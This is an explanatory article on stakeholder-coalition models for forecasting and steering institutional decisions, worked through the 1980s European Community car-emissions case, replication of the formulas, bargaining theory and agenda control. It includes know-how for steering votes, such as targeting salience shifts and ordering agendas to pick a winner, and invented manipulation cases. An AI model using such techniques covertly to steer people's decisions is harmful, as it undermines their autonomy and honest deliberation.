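# AI systems that model stakeholder coalitions to steer institutional decisions

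## What stakeholder models are and what counts as steering a decision

A stakeholder model is a method for predicting a group's decision by scoring the people and organisations with an interest in it. An analyst lists these actors and scores what each one wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has. A computer program then works out where the bargaining is likely to end. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, began building the best-known models of this kind in the late 1970s, and governments and companies have used them since the 1980s. An analyst can also change the scores and rerun the program to see which changes would produce a different decision, so the tool is useful for influencing decisions as well as predicting them.

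### Ten countries and a date

In the 1980s the ten countries of the European Community had to agree on how many years should pass before emission standards applied to medium-sized cars. Bueno de Mesquita used the case in a 1994 chapter, and Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint his scores:

| Country | Position (years) | Salience (0–100) | Clout |
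|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 80 | 0.16 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Denmark | 4 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 20 | 0.03 |
| Greece | 7 | 70 | 0.08 |
| Belgium | 7 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Ireland | 7 | 10 | 0.05 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 90 | 0.16 |
| France | 10 | 60 | 0.16 |
| Italy | 10 | 60 | 0.16 |

*Position* is the outcome an actor argues for, placed on a numerical scale, here measured in years. This public demand may differ from what the actor privately wants. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Bueno de Mesquita (2009) explained that he asks what people say they want because what they want "in their heart of hearts" is too hard to know.

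*Salience* is how much an actor cares about the issue compared with its other business. He illustrated it with an audience member who leaves the talk to take a call from the president because the call matters more. *Clout* is how much influence an actor could exert if it tried its hardest. The two often differ. Denmark had little clout but the highest possible salience, while a powerful actor focused on other issues may hardly affect the result.

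The list of actors usually includes more than the people who vote, since advisers, lobbyists and protesters also influence a decision. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) added a fourth score, *resolve*, for how strongly an actor prefers holding to its position over reaching an agreement. Higher scores mean less resolve, from 0 for an actor that will not compromise at all to 100 for one that will accept any deal. An actor may bluff about its resolve to win a larger concession.

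The ten countries settled on 8.833 years. The 1994 model had put the outcome at 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on.

A *winning coalition* is a set of actors large enough to decide the matter under the institution's rules. *Agenda control* is power over which options come to a vote and in what order. Both matter in an example from Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025), in which three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of a company's votes must choose a chief executive from five candidates, a to e. No shareholder has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the 20% shareholder is as good a partner as the 35% shareholder.

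The rankings in their example also show that the agenda and the voting rule can change who wins even when nobody's opinion changes. If the shareholders compare the candidates two at a time and vote honestly, candidate c beats every rival. If whoever draws up the list leaves c off it, the winner is d, the largest shareholder's second choice. If instead each shareholder casts all its votes for its favourite in a single ballot, a wins with 45%, although the other two shareholders both rank a last. The publisher's description of Bueno de Mesquita's book, which shares its title with the talk, likewise recommends changing the board's voting system to get your candidate made chief executive.

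### Forecasting, advising and steering

People put stakeholder models to three uses, and the software looks much the same in each.

Forecasting does not steer the decision. In August 2007 Bueno de Mesquita briefed the US National Intelligence Council on Iran's nuclear programme. His analysis used data from the council's staff but contradicted the estimate they had just produced. He says the official who argued with him that day went back over the reasoning and later wrote the reversal of that estimate. This is only his side of the story, but it shows the modest use of the tool, in which a forecast gives an analyst a reason to check an opinion.

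Advising takes the actors as they are and fits the client's plan to them. The World Bank piloted a stakeholder model in Mongolia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste to judge which reforms were politically feasible. In *At the frontier of practical political economy*, Nunberg, Barma and colleagues begin their account of that work by observing that reform programmes sometimes fail because they are politically infeasible. An adviser who learns that a reform will meet too much resistance can propose a smaller or later one.

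Steering means choosing whom to approach, in what order and with what message or offer, to change an institution's decision. It can target the actors, the options or the rules. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) calls this "political engineering" and considers it the ultimate application of such tools, with accurate prediction an essential step towards it. He said in a talk reported by the Kellogg School of Management (2010) that "if you can predict, you can often engineer the outcome".

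The car standard illustrates his point. Multiplying each country's clout by its salience gives the three countries that wanted ten years 49.6% of the total weight. If Germany's salience fell from 80 to 75, perhaps because another quarrel took up its ministers' time, the three would hold just over half. The weighted median (the position with half of the total weight on either side) would then jump from seven years to ten. This would happen without any country changing its position on cars, which could be useful to an adviser to the French carmakers.

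The jump would be an artefact of the scoring if an expert had misjudged Germany's salience by five points. The same change barely moves the weighted mean, the average of positions by weight, which goes from 7.39 to 7.43 years. So whether there seems to be a way to steer the outcome can depend on which summary the analyst trusts.

The 2011 paper also only briefly addresses the difference between predicting an outcome and engineering one. A model can correctly predict what will happen and still be wrong about what would have happened if someone had bought off one actor, because nobody observed that alternative. A good forecasting record is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can help steer a decision.

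Bueno de Mesquita evidently thought the difference between the uses mattered. The free version of his program gives little beyond predictions, and he told the Carnegie Council that offering more seemed "a little risky with apprentices". Students on registered courses and academic researchers could get a version with much fuller output. He also said that a situation is easier to manipulate when only one side has the model. In practice, advising is hard to separate from steering, because a ministry that reads "this reform will fail because of the teachers' union" in a printout also learns whom to see first.

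Bueno de Mesquita designed his models for negotiations in which someone can threaten someone else, and he does not expect them to work where pure market forces set the result. He also expects them to do less well where the same people meet repeatedly and trade favours across issues by voting for each other's bills, as legislators often do.

### Lobbying, hard bargaining and manipulation

Most steering is ordinary politics. *Beyond Lobbyists* (Struić, 2026), a study by an official of the Croatian parliament, notes that researchers mainly define lobbying as an exchange of information, in which interest groups selectively give busy legislators information they lack, at the right moment. Politicians often welcome this. In an OECD survey cited in the study, nearly a third of them named timely and useful information as lobbying's main benefit. Hard bargaining adds open threats and offers. Here,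 manipulation means steering that works by deception, by hiding who is behind it or by exploiting a weakness.

Strictly speaking, lobbying targets public officials, so the first column below gives open persuasion, the nearest equivalent, for a board or a private negotiation. The cases are invented.

| Setting | Lobbying or open persuasion | Hard bargaining | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A carmakers' association, under its own name, gives committee members a study of what a four-year deadline would cost | A small party says it will vote against the budget unless the deadline moves to seven years | A carmaker secretly funds a "drivers' group" that writes to undecided members as if it were local voters |
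| Board | A shareholder sends every director a signed memo in favour of candidate c | A shareholder with 35% of the votes says it will oppose the chair's re-election unless the board drops candidate a | A director tells each of two colleagues, falsely, that the other has already agreed to back a |
| Negotiation | A union shows the employer what rival firms pay | The union sets a strike date | The employer learns that the union's negotiator is ill and drags the last session through the night to wear her down |

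AI research draws roughly this line between manipulation and other persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes covertness and the use of emotional or cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass a person's deliberation.

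Sources disagree about what manipulation means. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the meaning varies by field. In medicine it may mean undermining a patient's consent through deception, in politics tricking voters, and in law inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend. Taken literally, the legal sense would cover all successful lobbying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) measures persuasion and manipulation together, by how far a conversation shifts an opinion. This is convenient for testing, but it gives an honest argument and a lie the same score if they shift someone's opinion equally far.

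Bluffing in bargaining is hard to classify. A negotiator who falsely says "this is my final offer" has deceived the other side, and Bueno de Mesquita called bluffing the game theorist's word for lying. Yet experienced negotiators expect it and allow for it. It seems reasonable to treat a bluff about one's own resolve as hard bargaining and a false statement of fact, such as an invented rival bid, as manipulation, though many people would draw the line elsewhere.

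Selective truth is a harder case for anyone who studies stakeholder models, because it is what the models are good for. Suppose an adviser tells the Greek delegation about costs and the Danish one about clean air, and everything the adviser says is accurate. Neither delegation knows that the other heard a different case, or that a model picked the order of the meetings. Nobody has lied or hidden who the client is, so on the definition used here this is steering without manipulation. Someone who puts transparency first could raise the serious objection that the delegations would have reacted differently had they known. The definition also leaves legality aside. An open bribe is a crime even though it deceives nobody in the room, and a front group may be legal in some places even though it does deceive people.

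Bueno de Mesquita's own firm set different limits, based on whose decision was at stake and who was paying. In a 2007 profile that the Hoover Institution published, he said the firm would not use the model commercially in election campaigns, take clients who wanted to manipulate US government policy, or work for foreign clients whose aims ran against those of the US government. It worked on litigation, mergers and regulation. The limits do not rule out any particular method, and it isn't obvious how work on regulation stays clear of government policy.

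### Language models and the cost of steering

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions, summarise documents and write text on request. An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, filling in a spreadsheet or sending an email. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next step, until it finishes the task or someone stops it. In older papers on stakeholder models, "agent" means a simulated actor that follows fixed rules.

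These systems matter to the subject because three costs limited what anyone could do with the older tools.

1. **Expert interviews.** The scores have to come from somewhere. A New York Times Magazine article, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, describes Bueno de Mesquita interviewing four or five experts to score 20 or 30 players on four scales, which makes 80 to 120 numbers for a single issue. The questions were narrow and carefully worded, as Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reported. This cost had begun to fall before language models arrived. Bueno de Mesquita sometimes worked from newspapers and journals alone, and for the last two chapters of his book students gathered the data through internet searches.

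2. **An analyst's time.** Someone has to turn a messy dispute into issues with numerical scales, convert the interviews into scores and rerun the model with variations. Scholz and colleagues observe that Bueno de Mesquita never described his way of collecting and interpreting data in the open literature, so a rival could not simply copy it. His firm's minimum fee in 2007 was $50,000 for a project with two issues, and most projects had more.

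3. **Carrying out the advice.** A list of the seven people to win over, in order, is worth little until somebody wins them over. Struić describes lobbying as historically a matter of direct, personal contact, in which long acquaintance and a name for reliable information keep the relationship going. That takes years and many people, and any of those people can refuse an instruction or talk about it afterwards.

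Struić expects AI tools that analyse bills, draft comments and write personalised messages to make lobbying cheaper, perhaps cheap enough for groups that could never afford it before. He also expects parliaments with their own AI systems to depend less on what lobbyists tell them, though they may come to depend on the companies that supply the systems. He argues conceptually and does not estimate the size of either effect.

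## How the forecasting models turn positions, salience and clout into a predicted outcome

All stakeholder models start from scores like those of the ten countries above. The simplest forecasts can be worked out on a pocket calculator, while more complex ones simulate rounds of bargaining between every pair of actors. The car emissions case is small enough to work through both ways.

### Weighing the positions

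The model first multiplies each country's clout by its salience to get the country's weight on the issue. Wise, Lester and Efird (2015) call this weight "exercised power" in *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)*, a guide to free modelling software from a Saudi energy research centre. Germany's weight is 0.16 × 80 = 12.8. Ireland has the same clout as Denmark but a tenth of the salience, so its weight is a tenth of Denmark's.

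| Position | Countries | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | United Kingdom, France, Italy | 33.6 |

The weights add up to 67.7. The weighted mean is the sum of each position times its weight, divided by the total weight: (4 × 24.8 + 7 × 9.3 + 10 × 33.6) / 67.7 = 500.3 / 67.7 = 7.39 years. The weighted median is the position where the running total of weights, counted from the shortest delay, passes half the total, or 33.85. The four-year countries contribute 24.8, and adding the seven-year countries brings the running total to 34.1, so the median is 7 years.

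For this arithmetic to work, clout scores have to add up, so that two actors scored at 30 can together block one scored at 60. Wise and colleagues warn that this can make clout the hardest score to get right. Positions have to be evenly spaced, so that going from four years to seven matters about as much as going from seven to ten. A scale in years can be uneven in this sense, because a carmaker that needs five years to redesign an engine won't see every year as equal. The experts also have to score what each actor demands at the start, not what they think it will settle for.

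The mean treats the decision as a compromise that everybody influences a little, and the median treats it as a majority vote. Neither includes bargaining, and both are well below the 8.833 years the countries agreed on.

### A contest between every pair

Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model adds bargaining. He originally wanted to predict wars, which probably explains why the actors in the model decide whether to challenge one another. Outsiders could not inspect the code because his former firm owns it, but he maintained that his papers contained enough mathematics for anyone to build a close approximation.

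In 2011, Scholz and colleagues at Australia's defence science organisation tried to reconstruct Bueno de Mesquita's model, which was harder than he had suggested. His notation changed from paper to paper, and he never defined some of the terms. The 1997 paper at first looked like the most promising guide, but one of its formulas did not fit the range of values it was meant to handle. They reconstructed the version he used from 1986 onwards. In the earlier version, adding more countries stretched the range of possible scores, making it hard to compare one year with another.

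The steps below follow their reconstruction, using Germany's dealings with France and the United Kingdom as the example. The figures for these pairs come from entering the ten countries' scores into the formulas.

The program first finds the position that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. An actor's vote between two options, j and k, is:

c × s × (|x − k| − |x − j|) / range

Here c is the actor's clout, s its salience and x its position. The vertical bars mean distance, and the range is the distance between the most extreme positions, here six years. A positive result is a vote for j and a negative one a vote for k. Actors therefore cast larger votes when they have more to gain. Seven years beats four by 21.45 to 12.4, but beats ten by only 17.05 to 16.8. The predicted outcome is therefore seven years, the same as the weighted median, and it is just as easy to overturn.

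The same votes give each challenger's probability of winning a contest:

P = votes for the challenger's position / all votes cast between the two positions

Third parties vote too, so an actor with strong allies can win a contest that it would lose alone. In a contest between four years and ten, the countries that favor four cast 24.8 votes and those that favor ten cast 33.6. Greece, Belgium and Ireland cast none because their positions are exactly halfway between the two. Germany, which favors four years, therefore has a 24.8 / 58.4, or 42.5%, chance of beating either France or the United Kingdom.

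The challenger then compares the value of a challenge with the value of leaving the rival alone:

E = s[P·W + (1 − P)·L] + (1 − s)·W − Q·K − (1 − Q)[T·G + (1 − T)·D]

In this formula, s is the rival's salience on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also used as the probability that the rival will resist. If it resists, it loses with probability P; otherwise it gives in. The part that begins with −Q subtracts the value of doing nothing, where Q is the probability that the rival stays put if left alone. In the model, a rival that does move drifts towards the median. T is 1 if this move brings the rival closer to the challenger and 0 if it takes the rival further away.

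The other five letters stand for utilities, meaning how much the challenger values each possible result:

| Symbol | Result for the challenger | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| W | It wins and the rival adopts its position | 2 − 4(0.5 − 0.5d)ʳ |
| L | It loses and adopts the rival's position | 2 − 4(0.5 + 0.5d)ʳ |
| K | Nothing changes | 2 − 4(0.5)ʳ |
| G | The rival drifts closer | 2 − 4(0.5 − 0.25(d + m))ʳ |
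| D | The rival drifts away | 2 − 4(0.5 + 0.25(d + m))ʳ |

Here d is the distance between the two actors and m is the distance from the challenger to the median, both as fractions of the range. The exponent r describes the challenger's attitude to risk. The constants 2 and 4 keep the results between −2 and 2.

On the first pass the program sets r to 1. If Q is also 1, most of the formula cancels out and leaves:

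E = 2d[1 − 2s(1 − P)]

The term s(1 − P) is the probability that the rival resists and wins. An actor will challenge a rival whenever this probability is below 50%. Against France, whose salience is 0.6, Germany's chance of failing is 0.6 × 0.575, or 35%, so E is 0.62 and the challenge is worth making. Against the United Kingdom, which has the same position and clout as France but a salience of 0.9, Germany's chance of failing rises to 52% and E drops to −0.07, so Germany should not make the challenge.

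### Risk, offers and further rounds

Nobody asks the experts how much risk each actor will take. The program works this out by adding up what all the other actors expect to gain from challenging it. A low total means that the actor is secure, and Bueno de Mesquita assumed that secure actors had chosen safe policies. The program converts each total, V, into an exponent using the highest and lowest totals among the actors:

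R = (2V − highest − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

r = (1 − R/3) / (1 + R/3)

The exponent runs from 0.5 for a very risk-seeking actor to 2 for a very cautious one. With Q at 1, Luxembourg gets 0.5, France 1.02, Germany 1.12 and the United Kingdom 2. The United Kingdom scores as the most cautious of the ten despite its extreme position, because its high salience makes it unattractive to challenge. It seems odd to infer a government's temperament from how attractive it is to challenge.

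It also has large effects, because the program now recalculates every E with the new exponents. Germany's expected gain from challenging France falls from 0.62 to 0.46, and France's from challenging Germany falls from 0.64 to 0.62. The United Kingdom's expected gain from challenging Germany falls from 0.64 to −0.36.

The expectations of two actors, A and B, determine what happens between them:

| A's E | B's E | Class of offer | Result |
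|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Conflict | The side with the lower E moves to the other's position |
| Positive | Negative, but smaller in size | Compromise | B moves part of the way to A |
| Positive | Negative and larger in size | Capitulation | B moves all the way to A |
| Negative | Negative | Stalemate | Neither moves |

In a compromise, B concedes a share of the gap equal to the size of B's E divided by A's. Germany and France are heading for a conflict that favors France, while Germany and the United Kingdom are in a stalemate. Before the risk adjustment, Germany would have conceded about eight months to the British (6 years × 0.07 / 0.64). The adjustment, a calculated exponent, removed that concession without any new information about either country.

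An actor may receive several offers at once. It accepts the offer whose proposer is best able to enforce it, and among equally enforceable offers it chooses the one that requires the smallest change in its position. Bueno de Mesquita gave no formula for enforceability, so Scholz and colleagues suggest that an actor concedes to the challenger with the highest expected utility. The actors then move to their new positions and the calculation starts again.

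One country's move can change the forecast a great deal. If Germany gave way to France and moved to ten years, the countries at ten years would hold 46.4 of the 67.7 points and the median would rise to ten. Countries that compromise end up between the original positions, so the program can forecast 8.4 years even though no country asked for that.

In a passage reproduced on thirdwave's personal web page *Predicting Politics* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explains that the bargaining ends when the median position shifts too little between rounds to make more talks worthwhile. Under majority rule, the median at that point is the forecast.

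Other tools share this design. Senturion, which the US National Defense University began testing in 2002, also starts with the median, then moves to risk, perceptions, proposals and revised positions (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, *Senturion*, 2006). *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) calls the spatial model in the Saudi toolkit similar to the 1997 expected utility model.

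### The forecasts and the actual delay

| Method | Delay (years) | Distance from 8.833 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted median of opening positions | 7 | 1.83 |
| Weighted mean of opening positions | 7.39 | 1.44 |
| Bueno de Mesquita, 1994 | 8.35 | 0.48 |
| Bueno de Mesquita, 1994, longer talks | 9.05 | 0.22 |
| Scholz and colleagues, after round 1 | 8.4 | 0.43 |
| Scholz and colleagues, after rounds 2 to 5 | 9.9 | 1.07 |

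Both published figures are much closer to the outcome than the simple averages are, but this is only weak evidence that the bargaining steps improve the forecast. It covers one issue, and the chapter appeared after the countries had settled. The chapter also gives two predictions, one on either side of the outcome, depending on whether the participants were "prepared to bear the costs of slightly prolonged negotiations", so a reader who knows the outcome can choose the better one.

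Scholz and colleagues' replication gave a forecast of 8.4, very close to the published 8.35. Their main check was on the expected utilities behind the forecast. The 1994 chapter has graphs of how Belgium, France and the Netherlands each stood towards the other countries, and the replicators compared the quadrants in which the countries fell with their own results. The graphs for Belgium and France matched completely. The Dutch graph instead matched their results for Luxembourg, so they concluded that the published graph was wrong.

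They put the odds of getting nine countries right by luck at about four in a million per graph. A lucky match is more likely than that, because the ten countries share only three positions and those with the same position will often land in the same quadrant. The reconstruction is still probably close to the original for this example.

### What the replication called into question

Their first criticism concerns Q, the assumed chance that a rival stays put. Bueno de Mesquita set it to 1 in a 1985 paper and to 0.5 in 1986 and 2009, and elsewhere often gave no value. Scholz and colleagues used 1 to match his 1994 graphs. With 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants in the Dutch graph. But his 2011 description of the old model gives 0.5 for cases where there is no independent measure.

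The choice of Q changes the prediction for Germany and France. With Q at 1 and before the risk adjustment, each expects to gain from challenging the other (0.62 and 0.64), so they are in conflict. With Q at 0.5, each thinks there is an even chance that the other will drift towards the median unprompted. Waiting is then worth 0.75 to both, the expected gains from a challenge fall to −0.13 and −0.11, and the conflict becomes a stalemate. An analyst advising the German government would give opposite advice in the two cases, and could not tell from the expert interviews which value to use.

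The second criticism is that the reconstruction failed on another example. The 1997 paper applied what seems to be the same model to a dispute over oil prices with 17 players. Scholz and colleagues tried both values of Q, and both gave "wildly different results" from the published ones. Either they had misunderstood something that didn't matter in the car case, or the published account left something out.

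The third is that the forecast doesn't settle down. They ran the car example for eight rounds:

| After round | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The median seems to settle at 9.9 years, then drops by two and a half years. Scholz and colleagues' version of the model runs for a fixed number of rounds. Bueno de Mesquita's stopping rule would presumably have ended the run at round three, when the median had stopped moving and before the later swings. The forecast would then have been 9.9 years, more than a year too long. The mean is far steadier but never comes within a year of the real outcome. Scholz and colleagues saw no reason in the algorithm to expect the model to settle, and concluded that it was too early to build software agents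 on it.

*Preana* (Eftekhari and Rahimi, 2014) later did better with the oil example. It calculates Q, the probability that a rival stays put, for each pair of actors instead of assuming it. In its interpretation, a rival stays put only if it survives a contest with every other actor. For each of those actors, the calculation adds the probability that the actor doesn't resist to the probability that it resists and loses, then multiplies these sums together. From Germany's point of view, and leaving out the two countries that already agree with France, France has about a 17% chance of staying put, far below both assumed values. The product also tends to shrink as the number of actors grows, so in a large dispute almost everyone would seem about to move.

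Eftekhari and Rahimi's program gave 8.15 years for the cars and an oil price of 13.11, where Bueno de Mesquita had published 13.00. The opening positions on oil ran from 12.85 to 14.25, so the two forecasts are fairly close. But Eftekhari and Rahimi had also added a learning rule that makes actors more cautious towards rivals who have beaten them. They chose its strength by experiment and found that the workable values differed between problems, so it is hard to say how much of the match comes from recovering the original model. They also compare their oil forecast only with another forecast and do not report the actual price.

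### What the 2011 model adds

Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model keeps the contests between pairs of actors but changes most of how they work. Ten countries would play 90 games in every round, because Germany approaching France is a different game from France approaching Germany. The model drops Q and instead has one actor make a proposal or hold back. The other can accept the proposal, make a counter-offer or try to coerce the proposer. An actor facing coercion can give in or resist, and resistance harms both sides.

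Each actor is unsure whether a rival is a hawk or a dove, and whether it is retaliatory or pacific. A hawk would rather force the other side to give in than compromise, even if it suffers losses itself, while a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory actor fights back under pressure, while a pacific one gives in to avoid further losses. Each actor starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability, then updates it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose hawks would make a threat 80% of the time in some situation and doves 20%. If France makes the threat, Germany's estimate of the probability that France is a hawk rises from 50% to 80%.

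A change in beliefs can change the outcome even if nobody's preferences or power change. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of a small armed group deciding whether to approach a government. The group values a deal at 100, being ignored or suppressed at 0 and another attack at 40. If it sees an even chance that the government will compromise, negotiating is worth 50, so it negotiates. If the government announces that it never negotiates with terrorists and the group's estimate drops to 30%, negotiating is worth only 30, so it attacks again. Both sides may then be worse off, even though the group knows more about the government.

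The new model also lets an actor propose a compromise between its position and its rival's, whereas in the old one it could only demand that the rival adopt its position. The program picks the proposal that is best for the proposer, which in practice offers the rival just enough to make it indifferent between compromise and a damaging fight.

Resolve, the fourth score, helps determine which of these proposals are credible. A high score means the actor is keen to settle. A proposal is credible if the target would give in to coercion, or if the move it requires, as a percentage of the range, is smaller than the target's resolve score. If France scores 30, a proposal to come down from ten years to nine is credible because it requires moving only 17% of the range. Coming down to eight would require moving 33%, so France would ignore that proposal unless someone could force it to accept.

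Resolve also affects how satisfied an actor is with a rival's approach:

U = [1 − (difference in position)²]^θ × [1 − (difference in resolve)²]^β

The exponents θ and β are positive, add up to no more than 1, and set how much each difference matters. Because the two parts multiply, an actor prefers a reasonable result on both to a perfect result on one and nothing on the other.

An actor's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives. The forecast for the round is the weighted mean of all credible proposals, averaged with the means from the rounds just before and after. This should make sudden jumps rarer than with a median. Clout, salience and resolve can also change from round to round, whereas the old model held salience fixed. The game ends when the actors' total payoff is expected to fall in the next round. The actors look only one round ahead because nobody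 in a real negotiation knows how many rounds there will be.

Bueno de Mesquita still relies heavily on rules of thumb to set the costs of coercion and resistance, update the scores and decide when to stop. He describes the stopping rules but omits most of the others, saying that other people's choices would probably work as well as his. Anyone rebuilding the program would have to invent the missing rules, much as Scholz and colleagues had to guess at Q. To account for uncertainty in the experts' scores, he varies the inputs at random and reruns the program many times to get a 95% confidence interval. This shows how much errors in the scores affect the forecast, but not whether the rules are right.

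### Other ways to model the bargaining

Other researchers start from the idea that negotiators are looking for a deal that leaves everyone better off than no deal. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, predicts that they will choose the outcome with the largest product of gains:

maximise (u₁(O) − u₁(N)) × (u₂(O) − u₂(N)) × … over all outcomes O

Here u₁(O) is the first actor's utility from the outcome and u₁(N) is its utility if the talks fail. Suppose that Germany and France are the only negotiators, that each one's utility falls at a constant rate as the outcome moves away from its own position, and that failure would be as bad for each as accepting the other's full demand. The product is then proportional to (10 − O) × (O − 4), which is largest at seven years, and the calculation involves no challenges or rounds.

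Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, compare several versions. One raises each actor's gain to the power of its clout. If France had twice Germany's clout, the pair would maximise (10 − O) × (O − 4)² and settle on eight years. Another version includes salience, but gives it the opposite effect from Bueno de Mesquita's old model. In his model, high salience makes an actor stronger, because it puts more weight behind its vote and is more likely to resist. Schneider and colleagues draw on a tradition in which the side that cares more is under more pressure to settle and so concedes more. They cite countries applying to join the EU, which accepted most of its demands because they wanted membership so badly.

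Denmark's salience of 100 therefore helps it in one theory and hurts it in the other. Both effects seem plausible, since a government that cares intensely may put all its ministers to work on the issue or may be desperate for an agreement, and a single salience score can't distinguish between the two. This may be why Bueno de Mesquita added resolve as a separate score. The Nash approach also has a problem with majority voting, which can leave some members worse off than no deal, an outcome the original theory rules out.

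Vote-exchange models cover several issues at once. Suppose Denmark gives the car standard a salience of 100 and a fishing quota 50, while France gives them 60 and 90. If France moves one step toward Denmark on cars and Denmark moves an equal step toward France on fish, Denmark gains 100 and loses 50, and France gains 90 and loses 60. Both gain overall, though other countries may not. In a model of the car standard alone, France would appear to concede for no reason.

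All models that use clout need a way to measure it, and when the decision is a formal vote, researchers often use the Shapley-Shubik index. To calculate it, they list every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, one member turns the losing coalition into a winning one, and a member's index is the share of orders in which it does this. The three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes each score one third, because the second to join always completes the majority and each of them comes second equally often. Under a unanimity rule, the last member to join is always decisive, so all members again score the same.

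The index gives an objective number without interviews, and Schneider and colleagues found that it correlated highly with experts' judgments of power in the EU. But it treats every coalition as equally likely, whatever its members want. In the car dispute, a coalition of Denmark and Italy would count as much as one of Denmark and Germany, although Denmark and Germany wanted the same delay and Italy wanted one six years longer. The index also covers only those with a vote, so an analyst who wants to include the carmakers still has to ask experts.

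## What theory says a map of interests lets an adviser change

The forecasting programs take the actors' scores and the voting rules as given. An adviser who wants a different result can try to change how much an actor cares, the order of the votes, what a vote is worth to the person casting it, or what the voters know. Economists and political scientists have studied these changes one at a time, mostly without Bueno de Mesquita's software. An adviser can use their results to judge when a change should work, provided that the map of the actors is right.

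### Salience and narrow majorities

A small rise in French salience would move the car standard's weighted median from seven years to ten, as the small fall in German salience did earlier. If a press campaign raised France's score from 60 to 65, the three countries that want ten years would hold 34.4 of the total 68.5, just over half. The weighted mean would rise only from 7.39 to 7.42.

The size of the lead makes no difference to the median. Before the change, the countries at seven years or below led by 34.1 to 33.6. Any shift of more than 0.5 would reverse that lead, and France supplied 0.8. This is only about 1% of the total weight, so it pulls the mean about 1% of the way from 7.39 towards 10.

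The same arithmetic gives the smallest change in each country's salience that would move the median to ten years:

| Country | Change needed |
|---|---|
| France, Italy or United Kingdom | Up by just over 3 points |
| Germany | Down by just over 3 points |
| Netherlands, Greece or Belgium | Down by just over 6 points |
| Denmark | Down by just over 10 points |
| Luxembourg | Down by about 17 of its 20 points |
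| Ireland | Even a drop to zero only produces a tie |

An adviser could use this to choose which countries to target, and those with the most clout would need the smallest changes. But every salience score in the original data is a multiple of ten, so rounding alone could hide a change of three points. Scholz and colleagues noted that the median is coarse and were surprised that Bueno de Mesquita preferred it to the mean, since his model lets actors settle on intermediate positions.

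Raising one country's salience doesn't change the outcome when the majority is large enough. If Italy had wanted seven years instead of ten, the countries at seven or below would have led by 43.7 to 24. Raising France's salience to the maximum of 100 would add only 6.4 to the other side's 24.

In the expected utility model, a larger rise in French salience would also protect France from a German challenge. On the program's first pass, Germany no longer expects to gain from challenging France once French salience reaches about 84.

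### The order of the votes

Three committee members must choose one of three options, and they rank them as follows:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The group's preferences go round in a circle even though each member's own ranking is perfectly consistent. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the one left over, the chair can choose the result:

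| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

If the options form a cycle, whichever enters last wins. The shareholders' candidate c beat every rival head to head, so c would have won in any order. Cycles can't arise if all the options lie on one line and everybody prefers options closer to their own position, as with the car standard.

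The table assumes that members vote honestly at each stage. If they look ahead instead and the chair schedules A against B first, member 1 can see that A would lose to C in the final, while B would beat C. C is member 1's worst option, so member 1 votes for B over A, and B wins instead of C. A chair who wants C from farsighted members should hold A back until the final. The order still decides the result, but an adviser who misjudges whether members look ahead will get the wrong result.

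When a vote involves several issues, majority preferences usually cycle. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey proved that if no option can beat all others, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. He extended the result to much weaker assumptions about preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). The sequence can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

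A budget shows how that is possible. Three members share 100 million between their districts, and each votes for whichever budget gives their own district more:

| Budget on the table | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 0 | 50 | 50 | Members 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 10 | 0 | 60 | Members 1 and 3 |
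| Third proposal | 20 | 20 | 0 | Members 1 and 2 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. After three votes, all three districts have less than they started with, and 60 million has gone unspent.

Real committees are unlikely to let this happen, because any member could propose the original budget again and win unanimously. The person steering therefore also needs the power to stop the voting at the right moment. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller used a geometrical argument to find that it is much easier to lead a series of votes towards the centre of the members' positions than away from it, and that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

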